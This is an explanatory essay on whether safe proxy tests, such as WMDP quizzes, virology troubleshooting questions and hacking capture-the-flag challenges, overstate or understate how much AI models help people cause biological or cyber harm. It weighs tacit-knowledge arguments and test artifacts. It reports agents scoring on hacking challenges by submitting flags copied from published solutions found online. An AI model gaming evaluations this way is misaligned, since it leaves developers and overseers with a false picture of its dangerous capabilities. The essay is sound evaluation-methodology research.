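# Do proxy tests overstate or understate how much AI helps people do harm?

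## What proxy tests measure, and what it means for them to be biased

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a large scale. Much of this testing concerns whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Companies use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In their published safety policies, the leading developers define in advance the *thresholds*, or levels of dangerous capability, at which stronger safeguards are due. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted a biological weapon.

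The thresholds describe what a model could do or cause outside the test. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for example, concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' wording on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The lower of OpenAI's two thresholds depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. The same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

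A test score doesn't measure any of these directly. Someone has to infer from a result such as "the model answered 85% of the questions correctly" whether the model would help a novice build a weapon, and that inference can overstate or understate the help.

### Stand-ins for an act that nobody can test

In a direct test, researchers would ask two groups of people to make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, give only one group the model, and count the successes. But each success would be the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, conclude that researchers have to rely on safe tasks that approximate the dangerous one, and they warn that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real settings. Data from real attacks can't replace these tests, because biological attacks are rare, failed attempts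 often stay hidden, and nobody can observe what the same attacker would have managed without the model.

A *proxy test* is a safe, cheap test that stands in for a harmful real-world task. Most of those in use belong to one of three families, each illustrated below with a harmless invented test item.

A knowledge quiz tests factual knowledge, such as whether baker's yeast dies at about 20, 40, 60 or 90 degrees Celsius. A computer can mark thousands of such answers in minutes. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology alone. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological testing of eight AI developers and thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz more than a real task. They suggest this is because the benchmark's designers wanted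 material for techniques that make a model "unlearn" hazardous information.

In a troubleshooting task, the model reads a description of work that has gone wrong and has to identify the cause. For example: "A baker's sourdough starter used to double within six hours of feeding. Since the weather turned hot it rises early, collapses and smells of nail-polish remover. What should the baker change?" The answer is to feed it more often. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains problems of this form about virology experiments, often with images, and its writers tried to choose questions that an internet search would not answer. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is more artificial, because its designers planted errors in published laboratory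 protocols for the model to find. Ho and Berg object that real errors may look different, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the contestant attacks a small system built for the purpose. For example, the system might be a fictional bookshop's website, running on an isolated machine, where the puzzle's author has left the staff password in a comment in the page's code. The contestant uses the password to log in, finds a meaningless string of characters called the "flag", and submits it to prove that the break-in worked. A cyber range is larger. It simulates a network in which the contestant can attempt a whole attack from entry to goal. Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step range as the best public evidence of what models can do, but do not treat them as a direct estimate of success in real crime.

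Each of these tests covers only some of the steps needed to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the making of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification, and a quiz may test only one or two of these. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) sets out a six-step cyberattack scenario, from the existence of an attacker to economic damage, and the study's benchmark informs the estimated chance of success at only one step.

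### Uplift, and three numbers that people mistake for one another

*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. A fair baseline includes a search engine, textbooks and online forums, because a real attacker has them too. If a study takes these away from the control group, the uplift it measures will include help that the internet already gives. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

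One can state uplift as a difference or as a ratio. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the difference between two success rates at one step of an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person alone

A rise in a person's chance of success from 10% to 50% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% are both fivefold, but the first is a difference of 40 percentage points and the second a difference of 0.04. Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it allows comparison between tests that use different scales, but it works poorly when the baseline is zero or high. From a baseline of zero, any gain makes the ratio infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of act possible for that person. From a high baseline, the maximum score limits how large the ratio can be. In 2025 Anthropic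 ran a trial in which people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon, and set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold gain. Ho and Berg point out that the group with internet access alone scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would mean 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100.

Whichever form one uses, uplift compares what people achieve, and most testing yields something else. Three quantities need to be kept apart:

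- the *model score*, which is how well the model does on the test by itself;
- the *assisted score*, which is how well a person does on the test with the model's help;
- *real success*, which is how often a person with the model would bring off the harmful act.

The model score takes by far the least work to get. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in mid-2025, by Ho and Berg's count. An assisted score requires volunteers, a control group and weeks of work, and nobody measures real success.

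A study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights illustrates how far the model score and the assisted score can part. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with little training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with public tools only. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan then graded it. On one measure the instruction that came from the model reached expert level across the domains. Yet the study confirmed a material gain for the people using it in the radiological domain alone. (A gain that a study fails to confirm may still exist, if it is small or the study is.)

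The experts graded written plans. A good plan is not yet a working weapon, so even an assisted score only lets us infer real success. Laboratory trials narrow this gap by having people do physical work with harmless material. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests measuring the yield of a non-toxic compound when the concern is a toxin. The model score may be closer to real success for an AI agent, a model that uses tools and carries out many steps itself, because less depends on what the person does with the advice. But a puzzle with a planted weakness is still easier to hack than a company with a security team.

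### Bias, noise and the date of the alarm

A score of 90% on a quiz is a true statement about the quiz. Error enters when somebody reads it as a statement about uplift, so bias is a property of that inference:

bias = inferred uplift − true uplift

A positive bias means the test overstates real-world uplift, and a negative bias means the test understates it. Both terms on the right must be in the same unit, either points or ratios.

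Random noise is a different fault from bias. Suppose a model truly adds 7 points to a novice's chance of success (the figures here are invented). One test, run four times, gives gains of 2, 12, 5 and 9 points. These average 7, and using more questions or volunteers would reduce the scatter. Another test gives 59, 61, 60 and 60, which is 53 points too high on average, and repeating it won't reduce that error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient": a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it is supposed to cover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes one way this happens, where the outcomes "only cover the slice of performance that the model makes easier". Such a test overstates how much the model helps. A test limited to tasks where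 the model doesn't help understates it if the model helps elsewhere.

Developers use cut-off scores to turn test results into yes-or-no safety decisions. They *rule out* a capability when they conclude from a test that the model lacks it, and *rule in* a capability when they conclude that the model has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives an example in which science undergraduates average 60% on an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The example treats a model score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level ability, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only "minor evidence" for the ability and calls for further testing. *STREAM* asks evaluators to set such cut-offs before running the test, so that the result cannot influence the choice of cut-off.

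There is a wide middle ground between ruling a danger out and ruling it in. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but it did not claim to have ruled those risks in. A test that overstates the danger keeps models in this middle ground for too long, so developers apply safeguards before they are needed. A test that understates the danger leads developers to clear models that are dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a danger the worse mistake and would design studies accordingly.

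Because models keep improving, a test that misstates uplift will also reach the threshold at the wrong time. If it overstates uplift by a constant *b* points, and true uplift rises by *r* points a year, the warning comes *b/r* years early. For example, with an overstatement of 10 points (the figures are again invented), the warning comes two years early if uplift rises by 5 points a year. If uplift rises by 20 points a year, it comes six months early, which a government might consider about the right notice. If the test understates uplift by 10 points, the warning is late by the same amount. When progress is fast, a test can therefore be badly wrong about how much a model helps today but only slightly wrong about when to act.

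### A four-step project

A small example with invented numbers shows that the direction of the bias is harder to guess than it looks. In the example, a harmful project has four steps, all of which must succeed. Choosing a method and planning depend on knowledge, while carrying out the plan and finishing the job are hands-on. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps have worked. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure in their model of cyberattacks.

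| Invented case | Choose | Plan | Carry out | Finish | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Novice, AI helps with knowledge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.1% |
| Novice, AI also helps with carrying out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| Skilled attacker alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 58% |
| Skilled attacker, AI helps with knowledge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

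Suppose a quiz measures the two knowledge steps perfectly. With the model, the novice's quiz score goes from 30% to 90%, a gain of 60 points. The chance of completing the project goes from 0.9% to 8.1%, a gain of 7.2 points. Anyone who treats the quiz gain as the real gain overstates uplift by almost 53 points.

The hands-on steps together succeed only one time in ten (0.2 × 0.5), so the project's chance of success rises by only a tenth of the improvement in the knowledge steps: (0.81 − 0.09) × 0.1 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. The hands-on steps don't affect the ratio, because they reduce the chance of success by the same factor with and without the model. The project becomes nine times as likely to succeed (0.81 ÷ 0.09), while the quiz score only triples, because a threefold gain at each of two knowledge steps compounds to a ninefold gain. The same quiz therefore overstates uplift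 in points and understates it as a ratio.

Whether to use the ratio or the difference depends on the question. The difference gives the number of additional successes, which would be 72 if a thousand such novices tried. The ratio is more useful to someone who trusts an existing estimate of the danger and wants to know what to multiply it by.

Suppose the model also helps at the bench, for example by looking at photographs of the work and suggesting corrections, and this doubles the chance of carrying out the plan from 0.2 to 0.4. Overall success rises to 16.2%, which is 18 times the novice's unaided chance. The true gain more than doubles, from 7.2 to 15.3 percentage points, while the quiz score stays the same. The quiz still overstates the gain in points, though by less than before, and it now understates the ratio by twice as large a factor.

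The table also allows only one try per step, but a novice who can tell that the work has failed, and who has material left, might try five times. If the tries are independent, the 0.2 chance of success becomes 0.67, and help with knowledge alone then adds 24 points instead of 7.2. Persistence matters for trials with people as well as for quizzes. Ho and Berg warn that even laboratory studies may understate uplift because they run for much less time than a determined attacker would spend, and may overstate it if they give participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get.

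The skilled attacker, who breaks into company networks, already knows most of what the quiz covers, so the model raises the quiz score by only 5 points, from 90% to 95%. The chance of success against any one target rises slightly more, from 58% to 65%. But the model also saves time, so the attacker can try ten targets instead of two. Expected successes rise from about 1.2 (2 × 0.58) to 6.5 (10 × 0.65), more than five times as many. Nearly all of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which the quiz does not measure. AI can raise the number of attempts, the probability of success, or the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues treat these as separate factors and multiply them to get expected harm.

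A chain of steps that either work or fail simplifies real projects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds risk models with such steps, acknowledges that they miss partial success, such as a botched early stage that makes the attacker easier to detect later. Help with one step may also improve another. For example, a novice who understands the plan better may do the hands-on work more reliably. Accounting for these effects would change the figures in the table, but the bias could still go in either direction, depending on who the attacker is, which steps the test covers, and whether one counts points, ratios or expected successes. For the novice, it depends mostly on the chances of success at the two hands-on steps, 0.2 and 0.5, and on whether a model that communicates in words and pictures can raise them.

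## The case that tests overstate: skills that cannot be written down

Several scholars of past biological weapons programmes doubt that words and pictures help much with hands-on steps. In cases they have studied, technicians with detailed written instructions and samples of the material still failed until people who had done the work before worked beside them. If the skill has to be learned that way, written questions test a part of the job that was never the main obstacle, and a model's high score overstates what a novice could do with its help.

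### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The argument rests on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright on the first try.

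The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, and a bakery has all of them. Nobody has written down that the left-hand oven runs hot, because everyone who works there knows it. Collins calls this "weak" tacit knowledge because somebody could write it down. Kneading is "somatic" tacit knowledge, a physical skill that people learn only through practice. The bakery also depends on "collective" tacit knowledge, because the buyer, the mixer and the person at the ovens have adjusted to one another over years, and none of them could set up the same bakery alone somewhere else.

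Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. Muscle memory is needed, for example, to draw off a liquid without disturbing the layer beneath it. Sense memory includes judgement by eye, such as seeing at a glance that a dish of cells is doing badly. Judgement by eye doesn't fit neatly into Collins's scheme, because a labelled photograph can teach some of it but the rest comes from having looked at hundreds of dishes. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the many small decisions at the bench that never reach the methods section of a published paper. Most of those are probably weak tacit knowledge, and a chatbot can pass on a tip that papers leave out as easily as one they include, if it has come across the tip somewhere.

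### What happened in the weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, drew on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that past programmes had much less trouble getting materials, equipment and documents than using them. The Soviet programme ran for about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion. It produced weapons, but its work on engineered pathogens, the main focus of its last two decades, never got beyond the exploratory phase.

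Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied the argument about unwritten skills to AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon from them. It took five years to achieve production. Scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and available know-how took three additional years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original design. She reports that the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

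Her book treats the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo as the terrorist counterpart. The group spent six years and about $10 million trying to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed at every stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy makes such failures more likely, because the way a covert group organises itself to avoid detection also stops its members from learning from one another.

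Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents were not enough even for the staff of a well-funded state plant. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the visiting scientists could answer questions, which a protocol can't do. The account doesn't separate what they explained from what they demonstrated, and a model with the right knowledge might have supplied some of the explanations. The Soviet state also wanted production on a scale that a small group would not need. Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the attacker that AI developers worry about, but it is a single group that had several problems at once.

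In the 2000s, leaders of synthetic biology, which tries to make living things as predictable to engineer as machines, were already saying that their field would let almost anyone do such work. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called it "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" in 2009. Jefferson and colleagues list this "de-skilling" as the first of five myths about the field, by which they mean misleading assumptions, though they say they are not denying the threat. Professional researchers were still struggling with every stage of the supposedly easy process, and student teams in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition, still needed guidance and collective expertise. At a workshop Jefferson's group held in 2014, participants compared the field to aircraft manufacture. Engineers build planes systematically from well-understood parts,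 but an ordinary member of the public can't build one and fly it.

These scholars don't treat the barrier as fixed, though. Revill and Jefferson conclude that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that analysts who ignore tacit knowledge still get a distorted picture of the threat. If email and online video could weaken the barrier, a model that answers follow-up questions might weaken it further.

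### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to the tests that AI developers use, the argument runs as follows:

1. Producing a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge that novices lack.
2. Written tests do not measure that knowledge.
3. Models that communicate in text do not convey it.
4. Therefore test scores overstate how much a model helps a novice.

The direction of the error depends on whether models convey tacit knowledge. If they do, tests that don't measure it miss some of the help, which pushes them towards understating uplift. Critics of the quizzes often show only that a quiz ignores laboratory skill. To establish that it overstates uplift, they also need to show that models don't convey that skill.

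The conclusion also holds more firmly for uplift measured in percentage points than for uplift measured as a ratio. Even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about everything, the novice's gain in the four-step example would still be ninefold, though her argument gives a reason to think the novice starts from a very low chance of success.

### How much skill the simplest route needs

The main reply to the claim about production comes from SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues write that people use "tacit knowledge" as an umbrella term for any know-how that any experiment requires. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they judge that the simplest path to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals who count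 on an attacker's inexperience are relying on a weak safeguard.

Foundational skills are still tacit, in that nobody learns them by reading, but many students learn them in ordinary teaching laboratories. The reply is therefore an objection to the assumption that needing tacit knowledge puts the work out of reach, not to the claim that the work needs it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that a biological agent is not yet a weapon, and that most threat assessments look only at the first stage of development. The later stages are processing, production in quantity and developing a means of dissemination. Each needs different expertise and gives the agent another chance to spoil or become contaminated. Both the American and Soviet programmes at times met contamination problems they could not overcome.

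To some extent, one side is describing a finished weapon and the other the least demanding form of misuse. The important question for AI policy is whether the least demanding form could cause harm on the scale that the developers' thresholds address. Outsiders can't easily check, because describing the simplest path would itself be dangerous. The wording of the thresholds somewhat favours SecureBio, since Anthropic's ASL-3 concerns people with basic technical training, many of whom would already have the foundational skills. The historical argument is stronger for complete beginners.

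### What the Virology Capabilities Test reaches

Researchers at AI companies accept much of the complaint about written tests. In June 2026, Liu, Ho and colleagues published *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI and the firm Tacit Labs. The paper says that the vast majority of biology benchmarks consist of narrow questions of pure knowledge, whereas real research is often ambiguous.

The Virology Capabilities Test was an earlier attempt to measure unwritten skills better, using 322 troubleshooting questions. People mostly learn how experiments fail by running ones that fail, so questions about failures draw on experience that textbooks leave out. The images also test some visual judgement.

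This design can test only knowledge that could be written down, because an expert has to write each question and its marking key. That includes weak tacit knowledge, which is worth testing because it is what a search engine is least likely to supply. The design can't test manual skill, or whatever the Stepnogorsk staff absorbed from months beside their visitors.

SecureBio gave portions of the test to three dozen leading virologists, who averaged the 22% mentioned in the previous section. Novices using AI models scored 28%, according to the article *Bio hazards*. By 2025 leading models working alone also outscored the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the model Beam among the highest-performing on the test's text-only questions. The version of the test it describes has 279 questions, but Beam's developers used only 107. They left out the 172 that need an image, which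 are the most likely to call for judgement by eye.

The experts run virology experiments for a living, yet they miss nearly four in five questions in their own specialities. The questions may be unusually hard, or experts may solve problems at the bench in ways that the test doesn't allow, such as trying something, looking at the result and asking a colleague. In either case, a novice who outscores them with a model's help has not become better at virology than they are.

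Developers describe the test differently. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says it tests "practical troubleshooting assistance" for laboratory virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says it measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge", which it distinguishes from the ability to carry out misuse from end to end. The Beam wording is safer, since a model can have the knowledge without any novice managing to use it.

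### From a right answer to a right action

The sourdough question in the previous section included the starter's smell of nail-polish remover. An inexperienced baker might not notice the smell, or might not think it worth mentioning. The person who wrote the question had already picked it out, and knowing which details matter is a large part of a baker's expertise. The baker also has to decide whether to believe the model's answer, then follow it and judge whether the starter has recovered.

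To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the baker reports the telling detail half the time and carries out a correct fix properly 60% of the time, and the problem goes unsolved if either fails. If the model's score on such questions rises 50 points, from 40% to 90%, the share of problems solved rises only 15 points, from 12% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) to 27% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6).

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a user without prior skill in the field can't tell good guidance from bad, and that even faultless instructions need adjusting to a laboratory's own water, equipment and reagents. Experts can judge the advice better, but they too have to confirm it by experiment.

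In a test from the company Gamow Labs, nobody picked out the telling detail in advance. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an AI agent received the records as they stood at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The researchers marked its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they already had the relevant knowledge.

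A well-written test question contains that kind of hint. People who know what to ask get more out of a model, so a score on well-posed questions probably describes an expert's experience better than a novice's. The 41% also needs some caution, because Gamow Labs reworked any task that a trial solver passed trivially, which pushes scores down. Each agent had only one run at each task and could lose marks for proposing a reasonable experiment that the laboratory didn't choose.

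### Reading raw laboratory data

In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a benchmark meant to test judgement by eye. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes its 100 routine tasks, which involve interpreting raw experimental data from a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle physical samples. OpenAI built the benchmark with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, and took the tasks from real experiments. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the materials as images of gels (slabs that separate molecules by size), plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings.

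The choice of raw data matters because earlier benchmarks used charts and images from scientific papers, which researchers choose for their clarity. Everyday work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that has learned only from published images could do well on the older benchmarks and still misread a smeared gel.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short, and it describes reliable laboratory assistance as a goal. So models can already do, though unreliably, some of the visual work that, on the older view, people could learn only as apprentices.

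Each BioBasicsBench task starts from a gel that someone has already run or a plate that someone has already grown and photographed. A novice's first gels may be too poor for anyone to read. High scores on the benchmark would weaken the claim that models can't help with judgement by eye, but not the claim that they can't help with manual skill.

### What a model can pass on

The claim that models can't convey weak tacit knowledge looks wrong, because novices with models outscored virologists on questions designed to be hard to look up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley anticipates this argument and objects that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a stock of tips that better tools could put into words. She argues that personal skill and a team's shared knowledge would remain even after all the tips had been put into words, though she doesn't deny that such tips exist or that scientists working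 side by side can make some of them explicit.

Bodily skill is harder to pass on. By her account, experts may do some essential things without being aware of it, and learners pick these up by working alongside them for a long time, often without either noticing. Nobody could have written these habits down for a model to learn from. A video might still record them, because a camera captures what experts do even when they wouldn't think to mention it. A model given live video of a novice could also point out mistakes as they happened. The novice would still have to practise, but correction usually makes practice go faster. So far this is a plausible extrapolation from what models do with still images, and establishing it would take a trial with people doing the lab work.

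How skilled a novice has to become also matters. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, grant that a recipe book doesn't produce a great chef, but think that novices who get repeated feedback from a model could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a threat. Their reanalysis of a 2025 laboratory trial also found that wrong advice from the models had held novices back, along with their lack of manual skill. Better models can remove the problem of wrong advice even if novices' manual skills don't improve.

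A team's knowledge is the least studied of these. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that no single person can hold all the knowledge a weapon requires, and that much of a team's shared knowledge disappears when the team splits up. A model has been trained on a wide range of text from every discipline involved, which might let one person do without some of the colleagues. But it has no experience with the particular project, its building or the quirks of its equipment. It would have to get that knowledge from the project's own records, and the agents in the Gamow Labs test chose poorly from a laboratory's records.

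### Laboratories that do the handwork

An attacker could also try to avoid the handwork by hiring a contract laboratory. These laboratories run experiments for paying customers, and some now use robots for most of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how far this automation has gone in a harmless case. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston and set it to find cheaper ways of making proteins without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed each round of experiments as a digital file, and software checked that the design made scientific sense and that the machines could carry it out. Robots then ran the experiments and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to plan the next round.

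The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The cost of the test protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram, and the yield rose by 27%. People only prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and supplies.

With this arrangement, a model's written output is carried out without a novice doing the lab work. This removes most of the ways a correct answer can fail to become a correct action, so a test of experimental design would overstate uplift much less than it does for a novice at a bench.

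The Ginkgo project doesn't show that a novice could do the same with something dangerous. Cell-free protein production suits automation because each reaction is a small mixture in a plastic well, and thousands can run side by side. Growing and handling living organisms involves more of the unpredictability that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. The project also still depended on tacit knowledge. Ginkgo's engineers had built some of it into the machines and software, and its staff held the rest, much as the manufacturer holds the skill in the comparison with aircraft manufacture. A customer can pay to use that skill, but has to send the company a design that its staff and software can inspect. An attacker who took this route would be hindered less by a lack of skill than by the need to get a dangerous order past the people who would have to fill it.

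## The case that tests overstate: features of the test that raise the score

A written test can accurately measure what a model knows even if it misses hands-on skill. But critics argue that tests also overstate the abilities they do cover. For example, a model may pick the right answer because it is the longest, or find the solution to a hacking puzzle on a website. Answer length and published solutions are *test artifacts*, features of the test that change the score without changing the ability it is meant to measure.

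### Right answers without the question

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The standard correction assumes that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score *p* is then:

p = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (p − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this formula a score of 85% means the model knows 80% of the answers, and a score of 40% means it knows 20%.

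Guessing raises scores but shrinks the differences between them. Suppose novices score 40% alone on a four-option quiz and 70% with a model's help, a gain of 30 points. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 20% and 60%, a gain of 40 points. Because people without the model guess too, guessing makes the quiz understate how much knowledge the model adds. It leads to an overstatement only when someone reads the model score without a baseline.

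The correction for guessing is too small when guesses are right more often than random ones would be. In the earlier question about baker's yeast, anyone who has made dough with warm water can rule out 20 and 40 degrees, and then has an even chance of choosing correctly. That shortcut requires some knowledge of yeast, but others require no knowledge of the subject, and WMDP, the quiz on hazardous knowledge from the first section, has many of them.

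Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, report that its questions cost over $200,000 to develop and that at least two experts checked each one. Yet a test-taker can often pick out the right answer by its form. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. After the standard correction for guessing, that score would imply knowledge of 28% of the answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the score at 42% and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

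A question-blind baseline measures the combined effect of such shortcuts. The tester hides the question, shows the model only the four options and compares its score with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues did this with three models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer on 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed independently at random. Leaked answers probably don't explain these results, because the best scorer, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release.

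O'Brien and colleagues set aside those 405 questions as answerable by shortcuts and kept the other 868. They were studying whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model from learning the subject, so they had trained otherwise similar models with and without that text.

| Training text | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
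| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Difference in points | 12.9 | 24.2 | 8.5 |

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points. Corrected for guessing, the share of questions it answers correctly falls from 37% to 24%. These drops probably overstate how much the shortcuts inflate the score, because removing the questions also discards some real knowledge. On the shortcut questions, the filtered model beat chance by 24 points with little specialist text to draw on, and the unfiltered model beat the filtered model by another 24. So roughly half of the unfiltered model's success above chance on these questions seems to depend on biology it had learned.

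Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from three general benchmarks without the questions, and read samples of the models' written reasoning. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing the only number with a 5 in it. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On a set of school science questions, when a model tried to reconstruct the question, its reconstruction matched the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered wrongly.

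*BenchMarker* (2026) applies this distinction in a tool that flags an item only if models can answer it from the options without inferring the question. Writers can then repair the item. Balepur and colleagues describe an item about heat-producing reactions that a model answered correctly without seeing the question, because the right answer, a car engine, was the only option not found in a kitchen. Replacing the engine with a gas stove removed the shortcut.

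These checks haven't become standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a study of how to remove hazardous knowledge from models, still measures success by plain accuracy on WMDP. Shortcuts raise the strongest models' scores less, because they help only on questions a model can't otherwise answer. If shortcuts raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, they add 12.5 points to the score of a model that can answer half the questions without guessing, and 2.5 points to the score of one that can answer 90%.

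### Answers that leak

WMDP is public so that outside researchers can use it, but this also means its questions and answers can end up in developers' training data. A model that has memorised an answer about virology can still give that answer to a novice, but its score no longer shows how much it knows about the rest of virology, which the quiz was meant to sample.

Competitors often publish write-ups of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges after a contest, and test designers then reuse the same challenges, so a model may have memorised the solutions. A memorised solution may be useless elsewhere, because the flag from one challenge doesn't give access to any other system. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking tools, treats contamination as a problem for every benchmark in the field.

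New challenges give a rough measure of how much leaked solutions raise scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites results from CTFusion, a system that enters AI agents in live competitions, where no published solutions exist yet. Agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, a reused set. Leakage may account for much of the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

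An agent can also find the answer online during the test. In the same work, adding web search to an agent raised its score on the reused set from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since a real attacker would also look up how a piece of software works, though they could not look up the flag.

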